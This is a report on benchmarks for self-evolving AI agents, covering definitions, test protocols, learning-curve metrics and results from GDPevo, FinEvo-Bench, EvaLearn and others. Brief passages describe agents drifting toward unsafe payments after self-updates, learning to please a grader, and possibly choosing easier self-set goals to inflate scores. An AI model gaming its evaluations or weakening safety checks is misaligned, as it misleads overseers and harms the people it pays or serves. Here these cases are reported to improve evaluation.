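# Benchmarks for Self-Evolving Agents: Measuring Adaptation Speed, Autonomy, Safety and Cost

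## What a self-evolving agent is and why one score does not describe it

A self-evolving agent is an AI system that makes lasting changes to itself based on its own experience. It may keep notes on past jobs, write new tools, reword its instructions or retrain its underlying model. Most AI systems change only when a developer trains, tests and releases a new version.

Benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks for comparing AI systems, were developed for systems that stay the same. A system's score is the share of tasks it solves. A self-evolving agent changes during the test, and this score does not show how quickly it improved, how much people helped, whether it became less safe or how much the learning cost. Researchers published many benchmarks to measure these things during 2025 and 2026, but none has become the standard.

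### The agent and its loop

The agents in this report run on large language models, the programs behind chatbots. A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. To book a flight or repair a program, it needs something that turns that text into actions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness. The model inside the agent is its base model. The harness is the code, tools, instructions and skills around the base model that let it act. It assembles the model's input, runs the program or opens the web page specified in the output, returns the result, and repeats this until the task ends. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) adds that the harness also determines where the agent stores its state, when it checks its work, how it recovers from failures and when it has to stop.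 An agent can therefore improve a good deal without any change to its base model.

Any agent reacts to feedback within a task, for example by editing code after a test fails. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from self-evolution by whether the change is in the program under repair or in the agent that repairs it. An agent that fixes a bug on the third try has improved the program, but it has evolved only if something from those tries stays in the agent and shapes its later work. A stored log that the agent never consults does not meet this condition.

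The loop runs as follows. The agent attempts a task. A scorer, which may be a program, an answer key, another model or a person, decides how well the agent did. From the record of the attempt and the feedback comes an update, meaning one lasting change to the agent's memory, skills, tools, instructions or weights (the numbers inside the base model that training adjusts). The next task then meets a slightly different agent. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, write the step as

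$$\Pi_{j+1} = f(\Pi_j, \tau_j, r_j)$$

where $\Pi_j$ is the agent as it stands at task $j$, $\tau_j$ is the record of what it did, $r_j$ is the feedback, and $f$ is the strategy that turns all this into the next version. The designer's aim is to find an $f$ that makes the total

$$\sum_{j=0}^{n} U(\Pi_j, \mathcal{T}_j)$$

as large as possible, where $U$ is how well the agent did on task $\mathcal{T}_j$. The total counts every task along the way. An agent that becomes good early earns more of it than one that becomes equally good late, and a score taken only at the end cannot tell the two apart.

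In practice, the loop often includes a gate that decides whether to keep an update. Zhou and colleagues treat each update as a proposal that the system accepts, revises or rejects. After a rejection, the agent continues unchanged. The measurements also depend on task streams and checkpoints. A task stream is an ordered series of tasks across which the agent keeps its updates. A checkpoint is a frozen copy of the agent at one point in its evolution, which researchers can test while the original continues to evolve.

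Gao and colleagues sort the parts that can change into four groups:

- **Model.** The weights change. The Self-Challenging Agent, for instance, sets itself programming problems and retrains on the solutions that worked.
- **Context.** This covers the instructions and the memory, that is, whatever text the base model has in front of it when it acts.
- **Tools.** Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, builds up a library of small programs for things it has learned to do.
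- **Architecture.** The control flow changes, or the way several agents divide the work. The Darwin Gödel Machine goes as far as editing its own Python code.

Where a change is made also affects how easy it is to study and undo. A developer can usually open a memory file and delete a bad entry. A change to the weights may affect many decisions and is harder to trace or undo.

One of the simplest agents of this kind keeps notes on its failures. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) tested it on 134 household tasks in a text-only simulation, such as finding a spatula or chilling a tomato in the fridge. The base model was GPT-3, and its weights stayed fixed. If the agent kept repeating an action and getting the same response, or used more than 30 actions, the harness stopped the attempt. The model then wrote a short reflection on what had gone wrong, the simulation restarted, and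 the agent tried again with up to three of its most recent reflections in view. In one common failure, the agent acts as though it were holding an object it never picked up, which wastes all its later actions. A written reminder to pick up the object first is enough to fix this.

Over 12 rounds, the agent with notes solved 130 of the 134 tasks. A comparison agent, which got fresh attempts but wrote no notes, stopped improving between the sixth and seventh rounds. Without that comparison, a reader could attribute the whole gain to extra attempts. The comparison agent is a rough early form of the matched-budget baseline researchers now want, a version of the agent that gets the same computation and attempts but keeps no updates. The budgets were not fully matched because writing notes used computation that the comparison agent did not use.

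### Three definitions and a borderline case

People disagree about whether Reflexion is self-evolving, because its notes concern only one task. Once the agent moves from the tomato to the spatula, its notes about the tomato are of no use. In *ExpeL*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2023) built an agent that carries lessons from one task to another. It attempts practice tasks as Reflexion does, compares its failures with its successes, and keeps a list of general lessons. The model can add lessons, edit them, or vote them up or down, and a lesson that loses all its votes is removed. The agent then gets one try at each unfamiliar task.

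Gao and colleagues define self-evolution by who controls the learning, which they call the "locus of autonomy". In ordinary training, engineers choose the data and schedule the updates. In a self-evolving agent, the updates come from the agent's own experience, have a lasting effect on its behaviour, and arise at least partly from exploration or learning that the agent starts itself. Gao and colleagues apply these conditions leniently. They regard evolution with no human involvement as an aspiration, and they include everything from "proto-evolution", such as rewording a prompt after feedback, to agents that diagnose and rebuild themselves unaided. They also include a category for learning during a single task, where they place Reflexion. This does not quite fit their condition of a lasting effect, because Reflexion's notes are kept beyond one attempt but not much longer.

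*SEA-Eval* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) defines a self-evolving agent as one that works in open-ended digital environments and has a memory that persists from one task to the next. One process draws lessons from each attempt, and another decides which lessons to keep. An agent that resets at every task boundary is "by definition, not evolving", however well it performs within the task. Reflexion therefore does not qualify, even though it improved over 12 rounds.

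*A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (Jiang, November 2026) instead defines self-evolving agents by which parts of the loop the agent supplies. It starts with four conditions: no human input once the loop is running, experience that comes from the current version of the agent, updates that survive the episode, and more than one cycle. It also requires self-reference, which means the agent itself must choose its goals, produce its feedback or write the content of its updates. Reflexion meets all of these requirements, since each attempt counts as an episode and the acting model writes the notes. Some systems that Gao and colleagues list as self-evolving do not meet them. TextGrad, for example, improves an agent's prompts through written criticism. When the stronger GPT-4o does this for the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, Jiang calls the result a fixed loop, because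 a separate model writes the updates.

The disagreement over human help probably matters more in practice than the one over Reflexion. An office assistant might learn its user's habits from being corrected. In the SEA-Eval account, a good agent learns from just such corrections and from undone actions. Under Jiang's first condition, a single correction that feeds into an update disqualifies the loop. Zhou and colleagues allow human feedback and approval.

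Some definitions also include success. *A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents* (Fang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) includes the goals of preserving safety and enhancing performance, and Zhou and colleagues want evidence that the retained changes helped. These are reasonable ambitions, but they are awkward for a benchmark meant to measure whether the agent got better or worse. If only agents that improve count as self-evolving, nobody knows whether an agent belonged in the test until it is over. For measurement, it is more useful to define a self-evolving agent broadly, as one that makes lasting changes to itself from its own experience, with or without new weights, and for better or worse. Reflexion then counts as a minimal case. These differences in definition are also one obstacle to a common standard, since two benchmarks may be testing different things.

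### What a success rate leaves out

The usual score is the success rate:

$$\text{success rate} = \frac{\text{tasks solved}}{\text{tasks attempted}}$$

Success rate is easy to understand, and the other measures mean little without it, because an agent that learns safely and at low cost is of no interest if it learns nothing useful. But when an agent learns from repeated attempts, its success rate depends on how many attempts are allowed. Reflexion reports solving 130 of 134 tasks (97%), counting a task as solved if any of up to twelve attempts succeeded. Someone who needs a task done on the first try should expect a lower figure.

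Two invented agents show what else a single score can leave out. Agent A and Agent B each work through a task stream of 500 expense claims. A tester takes a checkpoint of each agent before the stream begins and at three points along it, and runs every checkpoint on the same 100 held-out tasks, which the agent neither practises on nor gets feedback from. The tester also runs 50 safety tests on the first and last checkpoints, using claims designed to trick the agent into paying a stranger.

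| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate before the stream | 50% | 76% |
| After 100 claims | 72% | 71% |
| After 250 claims | 79% | 77% |
| After 500 claims | 80% | 80% |
| Human corrections and approvals | 6 | 140 |
| Unsafe payments in 50 safety tests, first and last checkpoint | 1, then 9 | 2, then 2 |
| Bill for running the model | $1,900 | $240 |

A leaderboard would show A and B tied at 80%. A gained 30 points to get there, 22 of them in the first 100 claims, while B got worse before it improved and finished 4 points above where it started. On 100 tasks, chance could easily produce a 4-point gain, so B may have learned nothing.

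A worse problem is that A's unsafe payments rose from 1 in 50 to 9 in 50, and the same updates that made it faster may well be the cause. Suppose A noted early on that small claims are nearly always fine and need no bank account check. Following that note would raise its success rate on honest claims but also make it more likely to pay dishonest ones. Researchers call such a change in safety-relevant behaviour across checkpoints safety drift, and they look for it by running the same set of tests at each checkpoint.

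B's small bill is also misleading because it leaves out the clerk's time. At five minutes each, the 140 corrections and approvals take nearly 12 hours.

Which agent is better depends on what the user needs. A company whose rules change every quarter would care most about A's first 100 claims. A company that cannot tolerate a stray payment would have to reject A's final version, though it might consider an earlier checkpoint. Real agents can differ just as sharply. Jiang and colleagues found that agents with comparable success rates differed by a factor of up to 31 in how much text they processed on individual tasks.

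### Five goals, and the question of who is steering

Gao and colleagues name five things that an evaluation of self-evolving agents should cover. Adaptivity is improvement with experience on familiar kinds of task, naturally shown by plotting success rate against the number of tasks or rounds. It can also be measured as adaptation speed, the improvement in performance per unit of experience. Retention is whether the agent still does well on earlier tasks after learning from later ones. The change in performance on those earlier tasks is called backward transfer, which is negative when the agent has forgotten and positive when later learning has helped. Generalization is how well the agent does on kinds of task it has not met. Efficiency covers computation, time, steps, calls to outside tools, memory growth and the hours people spend on oversight. Safety is whether the agent develops harmful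 or rule-breaking behaviour as it changes.

The figures for A and B bear on adaptivity, efficiency and safety, but not on generalization or retention. The held-out tasks were all expense claims, so nobody knows how either agent would handle travel bookings, and nobody retested the agents on the kinds of claim that appeared only in the first week. Gaps like these are common. According to Gao and colleagues, most benchmarks reset the agent between tasks, which makes it impossible to measure retention, and they consider retention the most neglected of the five.

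The survey separately discusses self-directedness, the extent to which an agent chooses its own tasks and ways of learning. WebRL, a system for training web-browsing agents, makes new practice tasks out of the ones the agent failed, and the survey credits this with raising the success rate from 4.8% to 42.4%. If engineers had picked the exercises by hand, more of the credit for the same rise would belong to them. There is no accepted measure of self-directedness, so the survey recommends that developers disclose three facts about how the evolution ran.

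Human help therefore counts under both efficiency and self-directedness, because the hours cost money and because the help affects whose judgement drove the updates. Agent B's 140 corrections and approvals took 12 hours of a clerk's paid time, and they are also a reason to doubt that even its 4 points were its own work.

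## How a self-evolution benchmark is run

Agents A and B might have scored differently if, before the test began, the tester had chosen a different order of claims or a different rule about updates. A benchmark for self-evolving agents therefore needs a protocol that sets these choices, as well as a set of tasks.

Most protocols follow roughly the same steps. The tester chooses the tasks and their order, fixes the base model or leaves it open, and decides what the agent may write and what feedback it gets. The agent then evolves while the tester freezes checkpoints and tests them on old and held-out tasks.

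### The protocol, step by step

The practice and test tasks should be related but not identical. If a test task also appeared in practice, the agent may answer correctly only because it stored the answer. If the test is unrelated to the practice, a score that doesn't improve is weak evidence that the agent can't learn.

The order of tasks affects results because each of the agent's updates builds on earlier ones. Testers often run tasks in order of ID number. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) found that in WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, this default order runs roughly from easy to hard. Shuffling the tasks significantly lowered performance in 6 of 8 cases, often below that of an agent with no memory.

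Starting with easy tasks does not always produce the best scores. In *Evo-Memory*, Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues (2025) ran household and science tasks from easy to hard and from hard to easy. Their best agent averaged 77% in the first order and 81% in the second, while a simpler agent averaged 57% and 69%. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) changed only the order of five learning episodes, and a different method came first in each of the three orders tested. When a benchmark uses one fixed order, a method may come first by luck, so testers should run several orders.

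The next choice is the base model. Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *SEAGym*, a system for running such tests, write the agent at step $t$ as

$$A_t = (M, H_t)$$

where $M$ is the base model, which stays fixed, and $H_t$ is the harness, which the agent may change. If each team brings its own model, a higher score may come from a better model and have little to do with learning. The model also affects how much a given way of learning helps. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *LifelongAgentBench*, gave agents records of their own past successes to read before each database task. With 16 records, an agent running on the small model Llama-3.1-8B rose from 19% to 75%. One running on Qwen2.5-32B, which was far better to begin with, fell from 82% to 72%. Fixing the model for the whole run does exclude agents that retrain their own weights. A benchmark that admits them can at least fix the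 model they start from.

What the agent is allowed to write can greatly affect its score. In *FinEvo-Bench*, Deng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code on 120 finance tasks under different permissions. It averaged 72 points out of 100 with no updates, 90 when it could write only memory notes, and 94 when it could write only skills, which are reusable written procedures. With both it averaged 89, because it split its lessons between the two and later often looked in only one. If the rules don't specify where the agent may store its lessons, the scores reflect its storage choices as well as its learning. The tester also has to specify what to erase. FinEvo-Bench closes the session and erases the conversation after each task, so only the notes and skills carry over.

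Feedback varies in both detail and timing. Deng and colleagues compared two kinds of feedback on an agent's report, a list of its faults and a complete reference answer. The list led to scores 4 to 8 points higher. In *FinEvolveBench* (2026), agents predict how 31 industries will perform in the market over the next 10, 20 or 40 trading days. They learn the outcome only when that period ends, because releasing it earlier would give them information from the future.

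The agent then evolves, and the tester needs to fix how often it updates and how many times it sees each task. In the main SEAGym experiment, agents went through 80 practice tasks five times in batches of 20. Comparing them with an agent that saw each task only once would mix up the effect of the method with the effect of more practice. Tasks also have to run in a known order. LifelongAgentBench notes that older benchmarks run many tasks in parallel to save time, which makes it unclear what the agent had already experienced when it met a given task.

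Testing should not teach the agent anything. Checkpoints therefore make no updates during a test, since otherwise the test tasks become practice. In SEAGym, Zheng and colleagues try checkpoints on 35 validation tasks during the run. At the end they use 55 held-out tasks of a familiar kind and 80 from other subjects, and they can also replay earlier tasks to look for forgetting. The gain on any task set $D$ is

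$$\text{gain} = \text{Perf}(A_T, D) - \text{Perf}(A_0, D)$$

where Perf is the average score, $A_0$ the agent before it evolved and $A_T$ the agent at the end. A tester who looks only at $A_T$ can miss a good checkpoint that later updates ruined, which happened in some of their runs. Anyone who wants to report the best checkpoint should pick it using the validation tasks, because picking it by its final test score would inflate that score. Jiang adds that the agent must have no influence over the test tasks. Some agents set their own goals, and such an agent could raise its score by choosing easier ones.

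### Four schedules

The simplest schedule is repeated attempts at one task, as in Reflexion, but this doesn't test whether what the agent learns helps with other tasks. Jiang and colleagues extend it in SEA-Eval with sequences of five tasks. Some sequences repeat an identical task and then change its details to test whether the agent's strategy still works. Others insert unrelated tasks between the repeats to test whether the skill fades.

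A stream of related tasks is closer to ordinary office work, where similar jobs come back with different facts. The tester has to decide how much to mix different types of task. *AgentStream* (2026) uses separate streams for each domain, then one domain after another, then all domains mixed together. In the mixed stream, the agent has to find the relevant experience among much that is irrelevant. When Deng and colleagues gave agents one type of financial work at a time instead of mixing types, the quality of the reports rose by 1 to 4 points, but the agents also broke slightly more compliance rules. General habits such as checking the evidence seem to carry over between types of work, while notes about other types seem to interfere.

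In the third schedule, the agent practises on source tasks and then takes a test on different target tasks. This provides fairly direct evidence that the agent carried something over from practice. It provides less evidence about continued use, because learning usually stops when the test begins.

Finally, a benchmark can keep agents working in one environment for a long time. EdgeBench does this and fits a curve to their progress. In *EvoArena* (2026), the environment changes, for instance when a codebase grows or a user's preferences shift. *EvoArena* reports accuracy on single steps and, where tasks form chains, on whole chains, which fail if any step is wrong. An agent that gets 90% of steps right, with mistakes falling at random, would complete only 59% of five-step chains.

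### GDPevo from start to finish

*GDPevo* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the practice-then-test schedule to business tasks. It has 240 tasks in 24 groups, four in each of six domains: customer relations, enterprise resource planning (purchasing, stock, expenses and staff records), finance, healthcare, law and data analysis. Tasks include resolving service tickets, advising on tax, transferring patients and reviewing merger contracts. Each group has its own environment, such as a company database, with five practice tasks and five held-out test tasks.

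Every group of tasks depends on company rules that a model should not know in advance. In the group on marketing leads, one rule sets priorities by sponsor status and another excludes blacklisted contacts. Each practice task reveals some of the rules, and the test tasks recombine them, which Zhou and colleagues call rule hybridization. A test task may need both the priority rule and the blacklist rule even though no practice task used them together, so copying an earlier answer will not work.

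AI agents build the tasks, and people only collect the existing benchmarks that the agents take ideas from. One agent proposes scenarios. Another plans each group of tasks, including a grid of which rules appear in which tasks, and further agents build the environment and the tasks. A calibration agent then attempts the tasks. It should score roughly 40–60% without practice, gain 10 to 30 points from practice, and still finish below 80%. Finally, six reviewer agents check for missing files, poor scoring rules and leaked answers, and at least five must approve. Each agent is a separate copy of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 running in its Codex harness.

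GDPevo's calibration step builds a gain into the benchmark by rejecting or revising task groups in which practice does not help. The benchmark therefore cannot show how often self-evolution would help in ordinary office work. This affects GPT-5.5's results most, because the tasks were in effect tuned to it. Other models' gains are better evidence, but they too come from tasks selected for being learnable.

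The experiments compared three kinds of practice with no practice. After practising, the agent wrote a skill file, and a fresh copy of the agent loaded it for the test. Code scored the answers, and each agent took every test three times.

| Agent | No practice | Practice with correct answers | Practice with scores only | Practice with no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 49.4% | 64.5% | 57.8% | 55.8% |
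| Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 50.6% | 67.1% | 59.3% | 55.1% |
| GLM-5.2 in Claude Code | 46.1% | 60.1% | 55.5% | 51.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Preview in Claude Code | 43.6% | 48.8% | 47.2% | 46.2% |

All three kinds of practice helped every agent, and correct answers helped most. In FinEvo-Bench, a list of faults worked better than a reference answer. The two results are compatible because a bare score contains much less information than a list of faults. Agents gained 3 to 6 points even with no feedback, probably from becoming familiar with the database. GPT-5.5 gained 6 points without feedback and 15 with correct answers, so only about 9 of the 15 seem to depend on having seen the answers.

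The base model mattered more than the method of writing the skill. Zhou and colleagues found that a one-sentence prompt asking the agent to summarise its experience worked slightly better than four ready-made skill-writing tools. With GPT-5.5, the agent scored 65.1% using the prompt and 60.8–62.7% using the tools.

Some failures are also not visible in the averages. In the group on court administration, DeepSeek scored 74% with its skill on the practice cases but 40% on the held-out ones, below the 48% it scored with no practice. The skill included the rules but not the conditions attached to them. For example, it listed some fees as never to be charged because they happened to be absent from several practice answers. Testing only on the practice cases would have made this look like a success. In a small trial with one group from each of three domains, skills learned from correct answers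 also lowered the score in five of six cross-domain tests, by up to 5 points. Skills learned from scores alone never lowered it by more than 1 point.

Zhou and colleagues compare these results with a ceiling of 91.6%, which they describe as the score of a model that has all the hidden rules. In their detailed account of the procedure, however, a person worked alongside GPT-5.5 on each test, and both could see the full practice materials, including the scoring code for the practice tasks. The ceiling shows that the tasks are solvable, but some of the gap between 67% and 92% may be due to the person.

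Once tasks are public, they can end up in the training data of later models, a problem known as contamination. A model may then know the hidden rules before it practises, which raises its starting score and makes the gain hard to interpret. GDPevo addresses this by continuing to make new tasks. Its first version had 120 tasks in customer relations, resource planning and finance, and its pipeline produced the other 120 in under two days. By comparison, experts spent about 1,200 hours on the 120 tasks in FinEvo-Bench. SEA-Eval swaps the details in existing tasks, which takes less work, but a model that has memorised the procedure would keep its advantage.

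GDPevo can renew the rules themselves, but it has not yet shown that a renewed set is as hard as the old one. Its second version added domains but replaced none of the original tasks. The calibration bands also depend on the model used to set them. If a later version uses a stronger model, a starting score of 50% will correspond to harder tasks than before, and scores from different versions will not be comparable.

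### From StreamBench to FinEvo-Bench

Earlier benchmarks settled fewer of these questions. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2024), in *StreamBench*, took seven existing datasets, shuffled each into a fixed order and gave them to agents one item at a time. The agent learned only whether its answer was right. Its score was the average over the whole stream,

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h(\hat{y}_t, y_t)$$

where $h$ compares the agent's answer $\hat{y}_t$ with the correct answer $y_t$, and $T$ is the number of items. Early mistakes therefore count. On medical diagnosis, agents averaged 53% with no memory and 71% when they stored only their correct answers. Storing wrong answers as well, clearly labelled as wrong, brought the average down to 54%.

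Wu and colleagues repeated some of the runs in five different orders, and the ranking of methods stayed mostly the same. This looks more reassuring than the results on five learning episodes, perhaps because the StreamBench streams have 750 to 2,147 items, so order effects average out. However, StreamBench has no separate held-out test, so it does not measure how well the improved agent would perform if learning stopped.

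LifelongAgentBench, from 2025, labels each task with the skills it needs, such as sorting or grouping records, so a tester can work out which earlier tasks should help. It has 500 database tasks, 500 operating-system tasks and 396 tasks on a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. Agents learned by rereading their recent successes, but rereading more of them did not always help. On the operating-system tasks, the Llama agent's score rose from 43% to 50% with 4 past successes and fell back to 44% with 64. On the knowledge graph tasks, the computer ran out of memory with 16.

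Both benchmarks tested a narrow range of ways to learn. Evo-Memory put more than ten memory designs through the same loop, in which the agent searches its memory, answers and then updates the memory. The paper's own design, ReMem, also lets the agent prune and reorganise its notes while it works. ReMem's gains were larger on datasets with more similar tasks, and the correlation between gain and similarity was 0.72 for one base model and 0.56 for another. A benchmark full of near-identical tasks will therefore make memory look more useful than it would be in varied work. Storing failed attempts lowered scores here too. One simple design solved 59% of household tasks in the main experiment but 25% when it also kept failed attempts, while ReMem had a smaller drop, from 66% to 57%.

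*EvoMemBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates memory within a task from memory across tasks, and knowledge of facts from knowledge of how to do things. It also compares 15 memory methods with models that simply read the history, to test whether an agent needs special memory at all. When the model could read only about 16,000 tokens (word fragments) at a time, the best memory method raised success on tool-use tasks from 28.5% to 43%. At 128,000 tokens, the best method added 8.5 percentage points, and several others did worse than no memory method.

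Their results on difficulty need more caution, because Wang and colleagues sorted the tasks into easy and hard by the base model's score without memory. On easy knowledge tasks, that model scored 52% alone and at most 50% with memory, while on hard ones it scored 0% alone and up to 13% with memory. They conclude that memory helps with difficult tasks and can hurt on easy ones. Some of this pattern would appear even if memory did nothing, since sorting this way makes the model without memory look good on the easy tasks and bad on the hard ones.

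FinEvo-Bench has the most careful design for a stream. It covers 20 types of financial work, such as calculating insurance payouts, with six quite different cases of each. Deng and colleagues shuffled all 120 tasks into three mixed streams and paired every run with a second run in which the agent reset before each task. The gain is the average difference between the pair,

$$\Delta\text{Score} = \frac{1}{KN}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(S_{k,i}^{\text{evolving}} - S_{k,i}^{\text{reset}}\right)$$

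with $K=3$ streams and $N=120$ tasks. Four agents gained between 9 and 19 points. The gain was 6 to 9 points larger on the last three cases of each type than on the first three, as one would expect if useful experience were building up.

The weak point is that the same model grades each report and writes the feedback, using one scoring guide for all six cases of a type. The largest gains were in report quality, which includes structure and coverage, so the agents may partly have learned what scores well under the guide. A financial expert's scores differed from the model's by only 1.6 points on average, but the expert used the same guide. The reset agent also does no reflection, so it is not a matched-budget baseline.

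The table sets out the main choices in each benchmark.

| Benchmark | What it fixes | What the agent may change | What it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| StreamBench, Wu and colleagues | Task order; right-or-wrong feedback | Any part; instructions and memory in the experiments | Accuracy over the whole stream |
| LifelongAgentBench, Zheng and colleagues | Strict task order; skill labels | Its store of past successes | Success rate by number of past successes shown |
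| Evo-Memory, Wei and colleagues | Task streams; search-answer-update loop | Memory | Accuracy or success rate; steps; effect of order |
| EvoMemBench, Wang and colleagues | Base model for all memory methods; when memory updates and clears | Memory | Accuracy or success rate; tokens; transfer |
| GDPevo, Zhou and colleagues | Practice and test tasks; hidden rules; scoring code | Any part; a skill file in the experiments | Held-out accuracy; gain over no practice; cost |
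| FinEvo-Bench, Deng and colleagues | Base model; three task orders; scoring guides | Memory and skills | Quality; compliance problems; gain over reset agent; tokens |

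## Measuring how fast an agent adapts

GDPevo and FinEvo-Bench report how much an agent gains, but two agents with the same gain may have needed very different amounts of practice. To measure speed, a tester has to score the agent at several points during practice. These scores form a learning curve, which shows performance $P(n)$ after $n$ units of experience. A unit may be a task, an attempt, a token or an hour.

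Benchmarks also differ in what they plot on the vertical axis. Some plot each checkpoint's score on held-out tasks, some plot the agent's score on each new task in the stream, and others plot its best result so far. A best-so-far curve can never fall, so it can't show an agent getting worse, and it tends to rise even when the agent only keeps retrying.

### Five measures and two invented agents

The simplest measure is success after a given number of attempts. If $a_i$ is the attempt on which the agent first solves task $i$, the share of $N$ tasks it solves within $k$ attempts is

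$$S(k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[a_i \le k]$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Reflexion's 97% is $S(12)$. For an agent in a task stream, the equivalent is $P(k)$, the score of the checkpoint after $k$ tasks.

A user who needs a certain standard before putting an agent to work may prefer to know how much experience the agent needs to reach a threshold $\theta$:

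$$n_\theta = \min\{n : P(n) \ge \theta\}$$

This is zero for an agent that starts above the threshold, and it has no value for one that never gets there.

The slope is the average improvement per unit of experience. It comes from fitting a straight line to the scores $P_j$ at points $n_j$, whose averages are $\bar{P}$ and $\bar{n}$:

$$\text{slope} = \frac{\sum_j (n_j-\bar{n})(P_j-\bar{P})}{\sum_j (n_j-\bar{n})^2}$$

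In SEA-Eval, Jiang and colleagues instead divide the change in score between neighbouring points by the number of tasks between them. This shows where learning stalls, but it is noisier because each value depends on only two scores.

The area under the curve, divided by the length of the stream $T$, is the agent's average performance along the way:

$$\text{area} = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T P(n)\,dn$$

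It rewards early learning, but also a high starting score. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) therefore subtracts the starting score and averages over $M$ later checkpoints and $K$ kinds of task:

$$\bar{\Delta} = \frac{1}{MK}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(A[t_m,k]-B_k\right)$$

Here $A[t_m,k]$ is the accuracy of checkpoint $m$ on held-out tasks of kind $k$, and $B_k$ is the accuracy before any learning.

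Finally, the gain as a share of the remaining room for improvement is

$$g = \frac{P(T)-P(0)}{P_{\max}-P(0)}$$

where $P_{\max}$ is the highest possible score.

Suppose agents C and D answer customer support tickets, and a tester scores each checkpoint on the same 100 held-out tickets. C's score starts low and rises fast, while D's starts high and rises slowly.

| Tickets handled | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
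|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent C | 20% | 44% | 56% | 64% | 68% |
| Agent D | 70% | 77% | 83% | 88% | 91% |

| Measure | Agent C | Agent D | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score after 10 tickets | 44% | 77% | D |
| Tickets needed to reach 80% | Never reached | 20 | D |
| Slope, in points per ticket | 1.16 | 0.53 | C |
| Area (average score) | 52% | 82% | D |
| Average advantage over starting score | 38 points | 15 points | C |
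| Total gain | 48 points | 21 points | C |
| Gain as a share of remaining room | 60% | 70% | D |

A company choosing an agent today would take D, which is better throughout the test. C gained more points per ticket, but D removed a larger share of its own errors. The slope also depends on when the test stops. C improved by 2.4 points per ticket over the first ten tickets and by 0.4 over the last ten, so a shorter test would have made C look like a much faster learner.

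### Ceiling effects

D could not have matched C's gain of 48 points because it started only 30 points below the maximum. This is a ceiling effect, in which a strong agent looks like a slow learner because it has little room to improve. Dividing the gain by the remaining room helps, but it requires a known maximum and gives erratic results for agents that start near it. For example, an agent that goes from 96% to 98% has closed half the gap, but it may just have been lucky on two tickets.

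Another correction uses the odds of success, $P/(1-P)$. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) fits curves in which each doubling of computation multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. By this measure C is ahead again, because its odds rose 8.5-fold and D's rose 4.3-fold. The two corrections rest on different assumptions about how much harder the last few points are to gain than the first few, and we can't tell from the scores alone which is right.

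Many open-ended tasks have no known maximum score. In one, the agent packs 26 circles into a square to make the sum of their radii as large as possible. Going from 1 to 2 is trivial, while a move from 2.634 to 2.635 set a record. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) therefore compare solutions in pairs and record only which is better, not by how much. They use these comparisons to calculate an Elo rating, the system chess players use, for each agent at each token budget. A 400-point lead means expected odds of ten to one. The method puts tasks with different scoring scales on one curve, but a tiny improvement counts as much as a large one if it wins equally often.

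Tasks can also be so hard that every agent scores near zero, which hides differences between agents. This floor effect matters for EdgeBench, discussed below.

### Slope and first success in EvaLearn

*EvaLearn* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measures learning over short sequences of related problems. Its 648 problems cover six types, from summarising to mathematics, and are arranged in 182 sequences of seven. In the main setting, the model sees all the earlier problems in the sequence, its own answers and a judge's feedback before it tries the next problem. The model carries nothing into the next sequence, so this is at most a minimal form of self-evolution.

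For each position from first to seventh, Dou and colleagues calculate the share of sequences in which the model was right, then fit a line to the seven values. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the steepest overall slope of the nine models, 2.08 points per problem, or about 12 points from first to last. Models without extended reasoning generally had steeper slopes than reasoning models, perhaps because they started lower and had easy gains to make, an advantage Agent C also has over Agent D.

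A second measure is the average position of the first correct solution,

$$P_{\text{first}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}p_n$$

where $N$ is 182 and $p_n$ is the position of the first correct answer in sequence $n$, or 8 if there is none. Lower is better. OpenAI's o3-mini had the best result, 1.57. It also solved 64.8% of problems overall, and a model that solved every problem with that probability and never learned anything would average about 1.54. The measure therefore says much more about ability than about learning.

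Comparing the sequences with the same problems solved separately is more useful. o3-mini scored 54.3% when it solved the problems separately and 64.8% in sequence, while DeepSeek-R1 fell from 55.7% to 46.4%. Four of the nine models did worse in sequence. The results show that a good starting score does not guarantee good learning, although the scores themselves are out of date because the models are from 2024 and early 2025.

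### EdgeBench and the log-sigmoid curve

EvaLearn's sequences end after seven problems. *EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from ByteDance's AI research team, lets agents work on a single task for at least 12 hours. Experts needed 57 hours on average for the tasks with recorded human effort. The 134 tasks fall into six families, and the project page (ByteDance Seed, *EdgeBench*, 2026) lists how many are public.

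| Family | Tasks | Public | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and machine learning | 39 | 4 | Reconstructing a gravitational-wave signal |
| Systems and software engineering | 36 | 13 | Designing a processor |
| Combinatorial optimisation | 19 | 14 | Planning vehicle routes |
| Professional knowledge work | 19 | 4 | Auditing insurance claims for fraud |
| Formal mathematics | 13 | 8 | Writing a computer-checked proof of the Prime Number Theorem |
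| Games and simulators | 8 | 8 | Playing the dungeon game NetHack |

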